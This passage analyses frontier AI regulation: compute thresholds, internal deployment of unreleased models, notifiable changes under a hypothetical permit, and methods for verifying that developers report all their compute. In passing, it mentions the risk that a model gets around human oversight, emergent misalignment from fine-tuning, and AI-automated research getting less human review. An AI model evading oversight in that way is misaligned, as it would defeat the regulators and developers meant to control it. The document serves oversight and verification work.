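The EU has a rule that resembles condition (a) of the invented permit. Before a large run starts, the developer must estimate the model's total training compute. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, the developer must keep tracking the total for the model's whole life. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The notice must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how the developer estimated it. The rule has only one threshold, and the invented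 model is already 36 times over it, so no later training would require another notice under this rule.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte with text dated July, also counts later training. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a developer trained a model with 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP and then ran five rounds of post-training at 0.03 × 10^26 each, the total would be 1.05 × 10^26 and the bill would cover the model. This settles the question of small changes that Orrick raised about the EU rule, but further training does not change the status of a model already above the threshold. The bill would also let the Commerce Department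 raise the threshold but not lower it, even as training methods improve.

### Models that never leave the company

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps in how these rules treat internal deployment. The first is that it is often unclear whether the rules apply to a model that stays in-house.

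The federal proposal, the clearest example, would require developers of advanced systems to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But it would prohibit only non-compliant "deployment", which it defines as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for years without facing that prohibition.

The two state laws define deployment in a similar way, so they require public transparency reports only when a model goes to outsiders. But they also have provisions on internal use, which Kwon and Casper consider the most explicit of any they studied. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also review its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively"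 inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to hours of use, the number of staff, or how much the company relies on the output. Use by 300 researchers under the invented permit might or might not qualify.

The EU AI Act may cover more of a company's internal work than its wording suggests. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume the Act excludes a model they keep in-house. Andrš starts with the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to OpenAI's own report.

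Kwon and Casper describe a legal argument for the same conclusion. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory introduction, treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its provider integrates it into such a system. Running a model internally usually means connecting it to tools and company infrastructure, so most models in regular internal use would qualify. The Commission's FAQ gives this reading some support, because it counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

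This argument has two problems. First, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a developer could say that its unreleased research model fits that description. Kwon and Casper argue that a related exemption, for scientific research, does not apply because speeding up commercial model development is product work. Their argument is sensible, but it does not fully prevent a developer from relying on the definition. Second, the Act concerns use in the EU, so a developer might try to avoid it by confining a model to its American offices.

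Andrš is probably right about models that staff in Europe use for ordinary business. The case is weaker for a model used only to help build its successor, the use that matters most for a limit on capabilities R&D. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

### When a change requires a new assessment

The second gap Kwon and Casper identify is that most rules assume a finished product. A regulator can assess a product at release and again at its next version, but an internal system may have no versions. The developer can fine-tune it daily, connect it to other systems and split it into variants for different teams, so an assessment from January could be out of date by March.

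The EU's Code of Practice deals with this better than the US laws do. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Kwon and Casper explain that it calls for new evaluations when training compute, inference compute or the model's access to tools changes past certain thresholds. Developers must also update their model reports, which contain detailed evaluation results, when capabilities change materially. The Code's examples of such changes include access to additional tools and more inference compute, so the February permission to start training runs could well qualify even though it used no training compute.

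The weakness is that the developer decides when its report needs updating. It must update the report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that a change has materially undermined its earlier case for the model's safety. If it considers each small change separately, it may never find such grounds. Article 43(4) leaves the provider similar discretion.

California and New York leave even more to the developer. Each developer must describe in its framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The developer chooses and applies the test, and a vague test will rarely require it to disclose anything.

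The FRONTIER Act's approach, by contrast, does not work for internal changes. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, such as releasing the weights or adding a new feature. Deployment means making the model available to third parties. All three of the February changes would fall outside this definition because the model remained unreleased. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria, but these would have to fit within the statutory definition. The planned revision of the bill could cover internal changes by defining them separately.

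### What regulators learn

The third gap is that the regulator learns about internal changes mostly from what the company chooses or is required to report, because these changes don't attract the outside attention that a release does.

Both state laws require large developers to send the government a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If the assessment for January to March covered the February changes, the state might read about them in April. It would receive the developer's conclusions without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking those conclusions.

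New York also requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. From registration, the state learns which companies to watch but not what models they have. As the laws stood in January 2026, New York required developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and California within 15 days. California, unlike New York, also protected certain employees who report concerns. These provisions help once something has gone wrong or an employee has spoken up, but nobody would have to report the February changes merely because they happened.

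Some rules let officials demand much more, including code and weights under the federal proposal. But officials first have to know that there is something to ask for. Kwon and Casper describe this as circular, since the regulator cannot demand the facts that would show a company is covered until it knows the company is covered. The problem is less serious for the few developers whose training runs are already public knowledge, though it remains serious for the individual models inside those companies.

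Kwon and Casper may be too pessimistic about the EU. They write that regulators will mainly see a high-level safety framework for internal models, because the detailed model reports are due only when a developer places a model on the market. But they also argue that most internal models in regular use count as placed on the market under Recital 97. If so, the detailed reports should be due for those models too.

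The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government quarterly summaries of internal risk similar to those in the state laws. It would also add yearly outside audits of whether large developers follow their own frameworks. For the very largest developers, it would add regular assessments by licensed verification organisations that cover internal use. An auditor with full access to company records could find the February changes months later, even if no rule had required the developer to report them.

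### Reporting the automation of research

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed that AI developers report on one kind of internal change, the transfer of AI research from people to AI systems. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* models these reports on US securities law, which requires public companies to file quarterly reports, and shorter notices when something important happens in between. AI developers would likewise file every quarter, and would also file a notice within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they have automated their research. The duty would apply to companies that have trained or started training a model using at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

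The filings would be based on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of compute that goes to autonomous work. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' time the AI replaced, but only as a supplement. They would also report what share of the AI's outputs people review, and whether the reviewers have enough time and information to judge them properly.

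Suppose the invented developer uses 60 million chip-hours for capabilities R&D in both June and July, under its limit of 72 million. Agents working on their own use 5 million of these hours in June and 20 million in July. Researchers check 2,000 of the agents' 10,000 outputs in June and 2,000 of 40,000 in July. The permit's 20% condition would show no change, but ARI's measures would show the autonomous share of chip-hours rising from 8% to 33% and the share of outputs checked falling from 20% to 5%.

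ARI would keep most of this confidential and would penalise knowingly false statements but never a truthful disclosure on its own. This is a good approach, because a company that fears punishment for its figures will be tempted to define them narrowly. ARI mainly lacks a definition of "material", which it leaves to later rulemaking along with the detailed measurement rules. Without a numerical threshold, developers would again decide for themselves when to file. The disclosure programme also covers only automated research. Of the February changes, the permission to start training runs would probably count, but switching off refusals for 300 researchers probably would not. ARI would address the change to refusals through its safety standards and government examinations, which also apply to internal models.

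### What a definition of a notifiable change would need

Kwon and Casper write that a regulator can define a notifiable change by its function or by mechanical thresholds. A functional definition might depend on whether the model does important work or has access to sensitive infrastructure. This is close to what the regulator cares about, but it relies on the company to describe its own systems honestly. Mechanical thresholds, such as a limit on total inference compute, are easier to verify but will cover some harmless changes and miss some dangerous ones.

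A combination seems best, with functions broken down into facts that records can show. Under the invented permit, the developer might have to notify the regulator within four business days if any of the following has happened since the regulator last reviewed the model:

- training of the model and its successors has added 5% to the compute of the reviewed version;
- the model has gained a permission on a fixed list, such as starting training runs or changing production code without a person's approval;
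- the developer has removed a safeguard that the review relied on, for any group of staff;
- the autonomous share of R&D chip-hours has risen by ten percentage points;
- internal use of the model, in chip-hours per month, has doubled.

These numbers are made up, like the rest of the permit, but they show that the burden need not be heavy. For a model at 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a 5% threshold is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if the regulator treated each notice as a new review, the developer would send at most seven compute notices before reaching the ceiling of 5 × 10^26. A one-third threshold would let the developer use 86% of its remaining allowance before sending any.

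Counting from the last reviewed version prevents the slow drift that the nuclear rule allows. The definition also has to avoid the word "deployment", or at least define it to include internal use, as ARI does. Otherwise it would repeat the FRONTIER Act's problem.

Under this list, the February permission and the missing refusals would both require a notice, but the fine-tuning would not. If the fine-tuning had caused emergent misalignment, records of compute and permissions would not reveal it. The permit would therefore also need to require fixed tests after each round of training, as in an FDA plan, and a notice whenever the results moved by more than a set amount. The model would need to have the tools it actually uses during these tests, since tools can change the score.

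Under an envelope permit, the developer could keep working after sending a notice, without waiting for approval. Setting the thresholds a little too low would therefore do less harm than setting them a little too high. Setting them far too low would still be a problem, because a small regulator could not read hundreds of notices a month and could easily miss an important one.

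## What a compute limit should count

A rule about compute, such as a duty to report a 5% increase in training compute, works only if the regulator and the developer count the same thing. A permit could limit the size of each training run, the total compute used to train a model, the number of chips the developer owns, or the share of chip time that goes to research. These limits restrict the developer in very different ways, and some are much harder to check than others.

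### Four possible limits

A limit on FLOP per training run is the simplest to write. The developer can estimate the size of a run before it starts, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a survey of legal definitions, describes training compute as easy to measure and verify. It is harder to decide what counts as one run. Under a limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP per run, a developer could stop at 4.9 × 10^26, save the weights and carry on the next day in a "new" run. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 gave fine-tuning a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, with a minimum cost of $10 million. Both that threshold and the EU's one-third rule raise the question of whether successive rounds count together.

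A cumulative limit, such as condition (a) of the invented permit, removes this loophole by adding up all the training of a model and of every later model built from it. The regulator then has to know which models descend from which. This is clear enough when the developer continues training a copy of the old weights, but less so with distillation, because the new model may start from scratch. Unless the permit counts the old model's FLOP towards the new one's total, a developer that reaches the limit can use its highly capable old model as the teacher for a new one whose count starts at zero.

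If a permit caps the number of chips a developer owns, the regulator has to count the chips but doesn't have to check how they are used. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how inspectors can compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with inventory records. They also recount a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China in a scheme that involved showing inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the equipment runs. An AI permit would also have to count rented chips, or the developer could get round the cap by using a cloud provider.

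A chip cap on its own allows very large models. In a year, the hypothetical fleet of 500,000 H100s could supply 4.38 billion chip-hours, enough for about 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If all of that went into a single model, it would be more than 12 times the permit's FLOP ceiling. The cap may also take a while to affect training. The research institute Epoch AI expects that developers whose total compute grows more slowly could still scale up training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving those runs a larger share of their compute (*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*).

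The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policy for it, favours a limit on the share of compute that goes to capabilities R&D, as in condition (b). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 66% of its compute for capabilities, including a small amount of customer work that it later trains on. Under the paper's example limit, the company uses 20% for capabilities, and the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. This kind of limit takes the most information to check, because the regulator must know both how many chips there are and what all of them are doing. The amount of R&D it allows also grows with the fleet. If the holder of the invented permit doubled its fleet, its monthly R&D allowance would rise from 72 million to 144 million chip-hours.

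| Limit | What it leaves free | What the regulator must check |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training run | Any number of runs and experiments, and all inference | The size of each run, and whether several "runs" are really one |
| Cumulative FLOP for a model and its successors | Unrelated new models, experiments, and all inference | Every round of training, and which model descends from which |
| Total chips owned | Any use of the chips, including one huge run | The number of chips, including rented and hidden ones |
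| Share of chip-hours on capabilities R&D | Any model size, given enough time, and growth with the fleet | The number of chips and the purpose of all their work |

Each of these limits depends on finding all the chips. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a developer can get round almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute.

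### From chips to FLOP

If the regulator knows which chips worked on a training run and for how long, it can estimate the FLOP with a short formula:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

The peak is the chip's maximum speed according to its specifications. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip achieves in practice. The figure of 347 million chip-hours for a model at the invented permit's ceiling comes from this formula, with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation. Any of the factors can be wrong, and because the formula multiplies them, their errors multiply too.

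A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026) lists the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, which rounds to 10^15. Halving the length of the numbers typically about doubles the speed. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists Nvidia's newer B200 at 9,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, and much of its apparent lead over the H100 comes from that shorter format. A regulator that assumed 16-bit numbers for an 8-bit run would calculate about half the true FLOP.

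The format also affects which limit is stricter. A training run needs roughly the same number of operations in either format, so switching to 8 bits makes little difference under a FLOP limit. But it roughly halves the chip-hours needed, so a developer with a fixed chip-hour allowance could do about twice as much training.

Utilisation is harder to estimate because chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A model at the permit's ceiling would take 463 million chip-hours at 30% utilisation and 278 million at 50%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given workload as an open research problem. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a machine's theoretical performance may not reflect its usefulness for large-scale training.

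Engineers can also raise utilisation by rewriting software. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) describes innovations that produce mathematically identical results more efficiently. Testing some of these at scale requires a lot of hardware but no large training run. The permit would have to define which operations count, because training software often repeats calculations to save memory. A developer that left out the repeats would report a lower total than a regulator that counted them.

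Idle time affects the count of active seconds. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7% of compute is idle, including spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use. For the invented fleet, 7% is about 25 million chip-hours a month. Counting idle hours in the monthly total gives an R&D allowance of 72 million chip-hours, and leaving them out reduces it to 67 million. Leaving them out seems better, because otherwise a developer could increase its allowance by plugging in old chips it never uses.

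Even the number of chips is uncertain when a fleet contains different types. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* converts chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei to H100-equivalents, but the result of any such conversion depends on which measure of performance is used. Codesota lists the same 16-bit speed for Nvidia's H200 and H100, so by that measure one H200 equals one H100. By SemiAnalysis's figures, however, the H200 moves data to and from memory 1.43 times as fast, which matters a great deal for inference.

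Suppose the invented fleet consists of 400,000 H100s and 100,000 H200s, and the developer uses all the H200s for R&D. The developer complies if chip-hours are weighted by 16-bit speed, because R&D takes exactly 20% of them, but is in breach if they are weighted by memory speed, because R&D takes 26%. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that compares chips for inference by memory and communication as well as raw speed, but no single ratio will suit every workload. The website version of Dean and Larsen's proposal would have companies publish the ratios they use. A permit should probably go further and fix the ratios in advance, so that the developer cannot pick the most favourable ones afterwards.

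Together, these errors can be large. If the regulator records 347 million chip-hours and assumes 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and no idle time, it will calculate 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But if the developer used 8-bit numbers at 35% utilisation, and the chips sat idle 7% of the time, the true figure is 8.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The regulator can also check the result against the size of the model and its training data. For many language models, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with one trillion weights trained on 80 trillion tokens would need about 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP. This calculation does not depend on chip speed or utilisation, but the regulator needs honest figures for the model and its data. It also works poorly for reinforcement learning, where the model uses much of the compute to generate its own attempts at tasks.

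### Whether a fixed limit keeps capability fixed

Baker and colleagues note that a compute limit may not serve its purpose, even with proof that a model used fewer operations than the limit allows. Developers keep finding better designs, data and training methods, so the same compute produces a more capable model each year. Researchers measure this as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. A 3x gain means that a developer needs one-third of the compute to reach the same capability.

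The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is about 3x a year, but it covers only pretraining and stops at 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, estimates about 6x a year. As a check, the paper also compares individual models directly, which gives results from 2x to 400x with a median of about 10x, but it describes this method as quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds 16x to 60x a year for models from 2023 to 2025, with post-training included. "Catch-up" means matching a capability that an earlier model has reached.

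| Yearly gain | What 5 × 10^26 FLOP is worth after a year, in today's terms | Chip-hours needed after a year to match today's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.5 × 10^27 | 116 million |
| 6x | 3 × 10^27 | 58 million |
| 16x | 8 × 10^27 | 22 million |
| 60x | 3 × 10^28 | 6 million |

At 6x, the holder of the invented permit could match today's largest permitted model within one month's R&D allowance, and at 60x it would need less than three days' worth of that allowance.

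The catch-up figures probably overstate what a leading developer could gain under a limit. A company catching up can copy methods others have proven and train on a stronger model's outputs, and it may tune its models to the tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes Chinese companies benefiting from American progress in several of these ways. However, a developer under a permit could do the same if some of its rivals had no limit, so a regulator cannot dismiss the higher figures.

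Algorithmic progress may also be less steady than yearly averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total gain over roughly a decade of about 3,360x at large scale, or 2.25x a year, but possibly only 20x at a very small scale of 10^16 FLOP. About 350x of the large-scale gain came from one change, the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which today's language models use. A fixed limit could therefore work tolerably for several years and then lose most of its effect after one such change.

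A fixed ceiling still slows progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, the combined gain is 15x a year. With compute fixed, only the 3x gain remains, so progress that used to take one year would take about two and a half. If efficiency instead grows 6x a year, it would take just under two years. These estimates assume that the compute limit doesn't slow the search for better methods, which it may well do.

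Limits on training compute also leave out the compute used for inference. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that training thresholds may become less useful as more of a model's performance comes from inference.

Compute thresholds are usually used to trigger extra scrutiny, not to set a ceiling. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defends them because officials can know a model's compute before training, whereas its capabilities often emerge only afterwards. He expects the threshold to rise over time so that it catches only a few frontier systems. A rising threshold makes sense for deciding whom to inspect, but a ceiling meant to hold capability steady would have to fall as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency grew 3x a year, the invented permit's ceiling would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP after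 one year. Belfield concedes that significant algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for his proposals.

An early version of S.B. 1047 tried to solve this by also covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. As training methods improved, the bill would have covered models trained with less compute. But someone would have had to judge performance with benchmarks, which gives up the main advantage of counting compute. After objections to the bill, legislators replaced this test with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which narrowed the definition.

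### Limiting training or limiting research

Lifland's main objection to limiting only training runs is that it creates a "software overhang". Researchers keep finding better methods in smaller experiments but cannot use them in a large run until the regulator allows one, and the developer then applies them all at once. If efficiency improves 3x a year and the regulator blocks large runs for two years, the next large run starts with a ninefold efficiency gain, before any increase in compute. In the meantime, China or other rivals could steal the unused methods. Lifland would therefore slow the research itself, and mentions a 10% cap on compute for AI R&D as an example.

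Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving their own successors) by a year. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any detail. It is also unclear how long such a cap would work. Cutting R&D from 66% of compute to 20% is a 3.3-fold reduction, but if the company's total compute grew fivefold a year, its R&D compute would return to the old level in about nine months.

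There are good reasons to doubt the build-up would be so harmful. *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit suddenly ends or someone evades it, and if progress can then catch up with where it would have been without the limit. A regulator can avoid a sudden end by multiplying the hypothetical ceiling by about 1.4 each quarter instead of quadrupling it at the yearly renewal. The total increase over the year is about the same.

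The unused improvements may also be smaller than Lifland fears if researchers need a lot of compute to find them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by a University of Chicago researcher, reports that the largest advances have historically needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which appears to be the same team's preprint, also found improvements that did not depend on scale and together cut compute by up to 3.5x on small models. It concludes that hardware restrictions can slow progress but not stop it. Tests on small models are weak evidence about frontier training, but both findings seem plausible.

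Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further by modelling investment in compute as a driver of algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out the possibility that software could keep accelerating by itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that possibility plausible once AI systems can do all AI research, even with no new hardware. A later Forethought note, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), treats the need for large experiments as one of the strongest objections to this view.

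If experiments do need a lot of compute, a cap on chips answers Lifland better than a limit on training runs. A developer whose runs are limited can move its spare chips into experiments and find new methods even faster, whereas a cap on chips makes training, experiments and customer use compete for the same hardware.

An R&D cap can itself cause resources to build up. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, an older forum post, finds that pausing work on software efficiency can make later progress faster if other resources accumulate during the pause. Under the invented permit, 80% of the fleet stays outside capabilities R&D. If the permit lapsed, the developer could move that 80% into R&D and have five times as much R&D compute within days.

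Simple caps are also easier to enforce. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* calls monitoring of training compute the most straightforward verifiable limit on AI, because data centres and their power supplies are visible. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who stresses that he isn't an expert, thinks that the tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready and that an international pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres.

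A cap on chips is simple, but it affects everyone who uses AI, because it restricts customer service and medical research along with the training of dangerous models. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues warn against broad bans on new data centres. If a slowdown becomes necessary, they would prefer that companies move resources away from the riskiest research. A share limit like condition (b) is much closer to that aim, and is the better choice if the regulator can check it. If the regulator can't, a cap on chips would still restrict both training and experiments, but it would have to be low enough to have an effect, and the regulator would have to accept the loss of harmless uses.

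## Checking that no computing work is missing from the records

A developer can show that a training run stayed within its limit by handing over the records of that run. Showing that no other run took place is much harder. Under the invented permit, the developer might report three training runs, all genuine and all below the FLOP ceiling, and leave out a fourth. The regulator could check all three sets of records and find nothing wrong. The fourth run could take a model past the ceiling in condition (a), and its chip-hours would be missing from the monthly total for condition (b).

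The usual method, compute accounting, starts with the chips. A chip can do only a limited amount of work in a month. If the regulator knows how many chips the developer has and can confirm what nearly all of them were doing, too little chip time is left for a large hidden run. Baker and colleagues prefer to count chip time because the other things a training run needs are harder to trace. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and code take up so little space that they are easy to hide.

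### From a chip count to a gap in the accounts

Baker and colleagues wrote mainly about rival governments checking each other, but a regulator could follow the same steps with a single company.

The developer would first declare the chips it owns and rents, and inspectors would check this inventory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to make sure they stay there. Baker and colleagues also propose following a random sample of chips from the factory until their owners destroy them. Chips sold before such a scheme began are a problem because nobody tracked them.

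The regulator then has to look for sites the developer left out of its records. Satellite and infrared images, news reports and the order books of data-centre suppliers can help. Baker and colleagues treat all these as supplements, because a developer could put a data centre underground or in an ordinary-looking building, or spread its training over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on the chip supply chain, which is narrow enough to monitor.

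A hidden data centre also needs people, who could report it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, not counting the workers who build and maintain the sites. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer regularly send staff to an office that the regulator controls, so that visiting it doesn't mark anyone out as a whistleblower. Whistleblowing will become a weaker safeguard as AI agents take over research, because fewer people will need to know about a hidden run.

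For each workload it declares, the developer reports the model, data and code. The regulator has to verify that the work happened as described and that it complied with the permit. Without the first check, a developer could fill any gap in its records with invented work.

Finally, the regulator compares the total declared chip-hours with the fleet's capacity. Suppose the example fleet has 360 million chip-hours in a month, and the developer declares 331.4 million as workloads and 25 million as idle time. The remaining 3.6 million, or 1%, are unexplained.

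In a fleet of this size, a 1% gap in the records comes to about 44 million chip-hours over a year, or roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is an eighth of the permit's FLOP ceiling, and about as much as the developer in the first example used for all the post-training of its new model. It is also equivalent to 5,000 chips running all year. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as thousands of high-end chips working for several months, so a gap of 1% is large by their definition.

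A developer that wanted to cheat would choose whichever step was easiest to evade, so the whole system is only about as strong as its weakest step. The developer could also cheat a little in several places, for example by hiding 0.5% of its chip time in a known data centre and another 0.5% at a secret site. Baker and colleagues suggest setting a stricter threshold for each step than for the total, such as half the total threshold.

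### How accurate the accounts can be

Baker and colleagues suggest measuring total chip time with electricity meters on each server's power supply. It is harder to work out how much chip time a declared workload really needed.

Suppose the developer reports a run of 10^26 FLOP and says that it took 69 million chip-hours, which is consistent with 40% utilisation. If its engineers reached 50%, the run needed only 56 million. The remaining chip-hours, about 14 million, could have supplied 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for undeclared work.

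The regulator could guard against this by crediting every run with only the time it would take at 50% utilisation. But an honest developer that managed 40% would then be unable to account for 14 million chip-hours, almost 4% of the month's capacity. If the same uncertainty applied to all the fleet's work, the unexplained share would be 20%. Baker and colleagues prefer the stricter assumption, set at the best utilisation achievable in practice, and suggest that the regulator could help honest companies to reach it.

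Another method estimates the number of operations from the power the chips draw, but this relationship depends on the type of calculation, the clock speed and the cooling. Meta noticed that its training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day, apparently because of temperature. Temperature effects can therefore be as large as the gap the regulator is looking for. A third method compares each workload's pattern of power use with the pattern such a workload should produce, which is close to what the 2026 experiments tested.

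Baker and colleagues accept that sensors outside the chips suit situations where it doesn't matter much if a relatively small fraction of computing goes undeclared, but it would matter for a fleet of 500,000 chips. A domestic regulator has advantages over a foreign one, however, because it can enter buildings and prosecute people for false statements. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, although their report also concentrates on agreements between states.

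### Replaying part of a declared workload

To check that a declared workload really happened, the regulator can run part of it again. Baker and colleagues trace this idea to Jia and colleagues, whose version from 2021 is known as proof-of-learning, and to Shavit's 2023 paper on monitoring compute, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*

During training, the developer saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals. The regulator picks a random pair of consecutive copies and loads the earlier one onto hardware it trusts. It then runs the declared code on the declared data and compares the result with the later copy. The two rarely match exactly, because chips do not repeat a long calculation exactly, but they should be very close if the record is genuine.

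A match alone is not enough, because a developer might be able to construct a record that replays correctly without doing the training. Choi and colleagues, also in 2023, therefore required that running the declared workload produce the claimed results and that there be no practical way to produce such a record except by doing the work. They proposed making the starting weights and the order of the training data random in a way the regulator can verify, which makes a record much harder to construct in advance. They also proposed checking that each saved copy of the model has most strongly memorized the data it was trained on just before it was saved, since models memorize recent data best. Their experiments supported these tests, but Baker and colleagues describe them as limited, and someone may still find new ways to forge a record.

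More recent designs extend replay beyond training. Baker and colleagues would check inference by re-running a random sample of the inputs, and a physics simulation by re-running a stretch between two saved states. They also link replay to compute accounting. If a developer has to account for nearly all of its chip time, it has little left for producing false records.

Reinforcement learning remains a weak spot, because nobody can fix a random order in advance for data that the model generates during training. Baker and colleagues think checks on how the model generated the data might solve this, but they do not have a finished method.

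The developer will also want to keep its weights and code secret. The proposed solution is a small trusted cluster. The regulator supplies and runs the chips, while the developer controls the room and everything that leaves it. The cluster releases only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order" between rival states.

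### How many samples are enough

If a share f of the records is false and the regulator replays n of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Each pick misses the false records with probability 1 − f, and the regulator fails only if all n picks miss.

| Share of records that is false | 30 replays | 100 replays | 300 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
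| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

These odds hardly depend on the number of records. Three hundred replays give about the same odds for a million records as for ten thousand, which makes sampling attractive for a large fleet.

The regulator has to weight its samples by compute, though. For example, a developer's records for one month might list 100,000 jobs, including one false entry that covers 18 million chip-hours, or 5% of the fleet's time. If every job is equally likely to be selected, the regulator has only a 0.1% chance of finding this entry with 100 replays. It should instead divide all the declared work into equal pieces of, say, 1,000 chip-hours and sample from those. The false job then makes up 18,000 of the 360,000 pieces, so f is 5% and the regulator has a 99.4% chance of finding it with 100 replays. These would take 100,000 chip-hours, or 0.03% of the month's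 capacity. A trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips could run them in about four days.

The formula assumes that replaying a false piece always exposes it. If it did so only half the time, 100 replays would still have a 92% chance of exposing at least one false piece. A forged record that is wrong in just a few places is a more serious problem, because f is then tiny however large the job is. Choi and colleagues addressed this by running some tests that take little compute on every part of the record and replaying only a sample, since replays take much more.

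Sampling cannot find work that the developer never recorded, because the regulator can only pick from the records it has. Even if it replayed all 100,000 recorded jobs and found no false entries, it would not learn whether the developer had run another job. Only a gap between the declared work and the capacity of the chips can reveal an unrecorded job.

### What chips could report about their own work

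The developer keeps the records in all of these methods. Chips could instead keep records that the developer cannot alter. This would need secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved basic software, and a secret digital key inside the chip that the owner cannot read or change.

In the design Baker and colleagues outline, the approved software checks which model, data and code each workload uses and signs a certificate with the key. A second feature, confidential computing, would let the regulator test the model without seeing the weights. Certificates would confirm declared work very precisely, but a developer could still delete one, so the chip would also count the certificates it issues. If the count is 1,000 and the developer hands over 998, the records of two workloads are missing. Of the proposals, this comes closest to proving directly that the records are complete, though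 it still depends on the regulator knowing about every chip.

A different approach puts the checks in a separate device. In the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which Petrie and colleagues described in 2024 and developed further in 2025, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared workload, or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. One option is an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

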